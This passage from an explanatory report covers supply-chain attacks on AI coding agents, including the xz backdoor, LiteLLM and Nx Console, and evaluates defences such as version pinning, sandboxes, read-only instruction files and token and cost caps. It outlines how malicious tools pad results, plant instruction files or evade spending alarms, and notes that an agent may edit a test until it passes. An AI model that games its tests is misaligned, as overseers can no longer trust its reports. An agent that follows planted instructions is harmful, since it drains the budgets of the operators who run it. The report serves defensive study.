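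The connection to xz wasn't obvious either, because OpenSSH doesn't use the xz library directly. Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a computer's background services, and systemd's library depends on xz. Freund first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, then found the problem in the official xz release. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so reading the repository wouldn't have revealed the whole attack.

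According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. Freund appears to have found it before anyone used it.

The half-second delay stood out because a failed login is short and easy to repeat. If an agent's run times vary by 12 seconds, detecting the same delay from total run time would take about 8,800 runs with each version.

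## Limits that contain the damage, and what they cost

The first defences apply before installation, because a compromised release can't delay, slow, stall or exhaust anything until it is installed. Later defences have to work with the bad dependency already in place, and each stops only some of these effects.

### Before installation

Pinning a dependency to an exact version stops the package manager from automatically fetching a newer one. NVIDIA recommends pinning against attacks like the one it demonstrated. Pinning an earlier version of LiteLLM would have kept the malicious release off McMahon's Mac, provided the pins covered indirect dependencies, since he had never chosen LiteLLM himself.

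Pinned versions also miss security fixes, and many ClawHub skills relied on outdated packages. Teams have to update their pins, so each update could install a bad release. They can't pin a remote tool server, because its operator can change the code at any time.

A waiting period blocks any release younger than a set age. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. According to The Hacker News, users were exposed for 11 minutes, so a one-hour wait would have protected them. A one-day wait would also have blocked the LiteLLM release, which was available for about three hours at most.

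Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody else finds the problem first. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because it crashed a computer, but most of the sabotaged NuGet packages would have behaved normally until 2027 or later. A small slowdown could also go unnoticed for longer than any practical waiting period. Waiting delays security fixes too, so teams need a way to make exceptions. An attacker can exploit those exceptions by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

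*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. The figures come from Bloom, a security vendor, but even a fraction of that would be too many to review by hand. Enforcing version pins and waiting periods in the package manager makes more sense than asking the agent to remember them.

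Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of the source repository and build process that produced a package. If users require it, an attacker with only a stolen publishing token can't get them to install a package built elsewhere. This requirement might have stopped the LiteLLM attackers, who relied on a stolen token.

The Nx Console malware could get around this check. The security company StepSecurity found that it could obtain certificates from Sigstore, a public signing service, and generate provenance records. With the right kind of stolen npm tokens, it could use the real project's identity to publish malicious packages with valid provenance. The Hacker News describes this as a capability and doesn't name any package published that way.

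Bloom found another weakness in npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved GitHub repository publish a package without a long-lived token. The system identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a project moved and someone else claimed its old name, the new repository would pass a check on the name. Adebayo reports that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, and that GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

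Even reliable provenance shows only where a package came from. Marak Squires was the legitimate maintainer of the colors package when he sabotaged it, so a signature would have confirmed that the release was genuine.

### During a run

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: blocking connections to unapproved sites, writes outside the project, and writes to agent configuration files anywhere. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce them because a host can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the resulting program does next. Even a simple test command may load dozens of dependencies.

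A sandbox with limits on memory, disk space and processes could have confined LiteLLM's runaway processes to a container, but only if the tool server that started them was also inside it. NVIDIA warns that hooks, local tool servers and skill scripts often run outside the sandbox, and recommends enclosing the editor and everything it starts. Full virtual machines add some overhead, but NVIDIA considers it modest compared with that of the model calls.

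The sandbox still has to let the agent edit the project, and in NVIDIA's demonstration the five-minute sleep left Codex's container through those edits.

Network restrictions mainly prevent theft and the download of further malicious code. They can fail when the attacker uses a site the developer needs. The Nx Console extension fetched its main payload from the Nx project's own GitHub repository, which a developer could easily have approved. In LeechHijack, a tool fetches outside work for the agent to do. Restrictions could stop this if the tool runs locally, but not if it runs remotely, because a remote tool connects from someone else's machine.

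Blocking connections can also interrupt legitimate work. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an action would break the sandbox's rules, because an attacker could exploit an approval that the host has saved. During an overnight run nobody can answer, so the agent has to continue without the connection or stop.

NVIDIA's stricter rule for instruction files is that only the user should be able to change them, by hand, and the host shouldn't offer an option to approve an agent's edit. To follow this rule, Codex would have to protect AGENTS.md as it already protects the .codex and .agents folders. It would also have to block the agent from creating new instruction files, since Codex reads them from several levels of a project.

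Protection for the agent's instruction files needs to cover changes made by installation and build scripts, which may run before the agent's sandbox exists. One option is to restore the files from a reviewed copy just before the agent starts. The agent then can't update its own standing instructions, so a person has to do it.

NVIDIA excludes manipulated tool output from its guide and treats it as the user's responsibility. A tool can pad its results or withhold an answer without writing a forbidden file or opening a forbidden connection. It can therefore run up a large bill from inside a well-built sandbox, so the operator needs a budget to limit the loss.

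| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning, waiting periods and provenance | All four effects, if they keep the bad release out | All four, if it gets through |
| Sandbox with resource limits | Exhaustion of the computer | Delays, slowdowns, stalls and model bills |
| Restricted network access | Effects that depend on a blocked connection | Effects that need no connection or use an approved site |
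| Read-only instruction files | Any of the four that a planted file would cause | The same effects from a skill, a tool server or edited source code |
| Timeouts | Very long delays and waits for a reply that never comes | Short delays, gradual slowdowns and loops of quick steps |
| Caps on input, calls and cost | Endless loops and exhausted accounts | Delays that use no tokens, and the loss of the interrupted task |

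### Caps on input, calls and cost

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues combined their alarm for growing inputs with three kinds of cap. The host checks them after a tool returns its result and before it sends that result to the model. The researchers tested three settings:

| Cap | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
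| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The checks take a few millionths of a second. But even the relaxed limit of 30 tool calls would be too tight for many coding agents. Kumar's 600 published coding runs had median lengths of 60 turns or more, so that limit would probably end most of them. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to choose their own limits.

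The combined controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings. The growth alarm made the most difference. When the researchers switched it off for one example of each of the six types of attack, the caps still stopped all six, but five of them cost 4 to 15 times as much before they were stopped. Switching off any one cap made no difference in these examples, because the alarm or another cap stopped the attack at the same point.

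The researchers replayed saved token counts and tool calls through the controls to see when each session would have ended. This is weaker evidence than a live attack because a recorded attack can't adapt. A real attacker who saw sessions ending early could publish a new version that returns smaller results, spreads them across more tools or asks for longer answers. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

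To address part of this problem, Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the moderate setting to construct seven sequences, six of them designed to avoid the growth alarm. The controls stopped all seven by the time they had cost 10.5 cents, but this was another offline test.

The researchers also ran live attacks. In one set of 25 sessions, the controls stopped 23 and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. In another ten, they tried one of the designs meant to avoid the alarm, and the controls stopped every session on the second turn. Five of those ten used a cost cap of 0.6 cents. These tests show that a host can act before the next model call, but they don't describe an attacker who studied the failures and tried again.

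An attacker who knows the caps can also use the full allowance in every session. At ten cents each, 1,000 sessions a day would cost $100, compared with $14 at the average cost of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sessions. The operator also needs a limit for the whole account, although one compromised tool could then use up a budget that other agents share.

Spending can exceed a cost cap because the host adds up the bill between calls. One attack spent 12.8 cents despite the ten-cent cap. The excess could be much larger with an expensive model and a long history. A host can reduce this risk by estimating the price of the next call before making it. If several agents share a budget, the host also has to set aside that amount, or they could all spend the same remaining dollar.

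### When the cap stops honest work

A budget that stops a runaway agent also stops its task, so an attacker can still cause an outage by padding a few replies. Saving the unfinished work would help. Disabling the suspicious tool and letting the agent try another way would also help, but some tasks can't be done without that tool.

Caps can cause the same damage even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues applied the moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns to 60 legitimate workflows, each with 8 to 12 steps. The limit interrupted all 60 on the sixth turn.

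The researchers then changed the rule to limit consecutive turns only when the input was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the combined controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But they had used those workflows to design the rule, so this wasn't an independent test. The change could also help an attack like Work Loop if each round adds little text.

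The ten-cent cost cap still stopped seven of the 60 workflows. The researchers therefore tried a budget that increases as the agent makes progress. It starts at ten cents and rises to 13 when the host has confirmed seven of the task's ten milestones, then to 16 when it has confirmed all ten. The last increase leaves money for the final answer. Reports of progress from the model or a tool don't raise the budget.

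They compared this budget with a fixed ten-cent cap on 24 legitimate tasks, using Mistral Small 4 and switching off the other controls:

| Result | Fixed cap | Progress-based budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Tasks lost to tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by completed tasks | $0.183 | $0.123 |

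The fixed cap made each session slightly cheaper but each completed task about 50% more expensive, because the operator also paid for the nine interrupted tasks.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking progress, because the progress-based budget also allowed up to six cents more than the fixed cap. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have let the agent complete just as many of these tasks. With progress checks, an attacker can't trigger the extra spending by keeping the agent busy, but the comparison didn't test this because none of the 24 tasks included an attack.

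### Who verifies progress

In the experiment, the host could verify progress because the researchers had written ten ordered milestones and an exact answer for every task. An operator could do something similar for routine work, such as processing a fixed set of invoices. This is much harder when the task is to improve a confusing web page, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Software tests, which seem like natural milestones for a coding agent, need protection. An agent may edit a test until it passes, and a compromised package that runs during the tests may be able to fake the result. The host should keep its own copy of the tests and run them where neither the agent nor the suspect package can change the outcome. This isn't fully possible if the package is part of the program being tested.

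The milestones also have to match what the user asked for, because an agent in a work loop may complete real but unnecessary jobs, each with a checkable result. If the host released money for every completed job, it would also pay for the jobs the attack created.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Most of it appeared when the fixed cap's run came first and had no cached text to reuse. When that run came second, the agent completed only two more of the 12 tasks under the progress-based budget than under the fixed cap.

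A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed 9 of 12 different tasks under the progress-based budget, which interrupted none of them. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a fixed ten-cent cap would have allowed seven. This supports the idea of a progress-based budget, but the two tests cover only 36 structured tasks. An operator would need to test such a budget with the chosen model, its prices and the team's usual tasks before using it for a long coding job.

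### How common the limits are

Zhang and colleagues checked whether developers already use such controls. They searched the code in 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and the software that connects to them, looking for limits on input size, rates, repeated calls or spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had any of these limits. Of those, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

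The search matched patterns in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go code collected up to 30 March 2026. The researchers reviewed 20 repositories with a detected limit and 20 without one, and agreed with the search in every case. A further check of 80 repositories with no detected limit changed none of their classifications.

The result is weak evidence of how well agents are protected, because the search covered tool servers and connection software but not hosts. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that the host should control spending, since only the host has access to the task, the budget and what is about to be sent to the model. A tool server can help by keeping its results short, but an attacker who controls the server has no reason to do so.

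Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption, or runaway resource use, rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, while supply-chain risk fell from third to fourth. The entry on unbounded consumption now calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it crosses a limit. Counting requests is no longer enough because, according to Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security (quoted by ReversingLabs), one user request can lead to hundreds of operations.

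OWASP has a separate list of risks for agents, first published in December 2025. Its supply-chain entry covers compromised tools, prompts and plugins that change an agent's behaviour, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Another entry covers errors that spread from one agent to others. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to turn such guidance into controls that operate while an agent runs.

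Agent products ship with widely different limits, and even Gemini CLI's relatively strict defaults would miss many of the attacks described earlier. Gemini CLI stops the agent after five identical tool calls, but a tool can avoid triggering this limit by requiring a new step number in each call. It also stops the agent after 100 turns, but Clawdrain needed far fewer. An agent can still run up a large bill within that limit. If it starts with 19,000 input tokens and each turn adds 1,000, it will use a total of 6.85 million input tokens over 100 turns.
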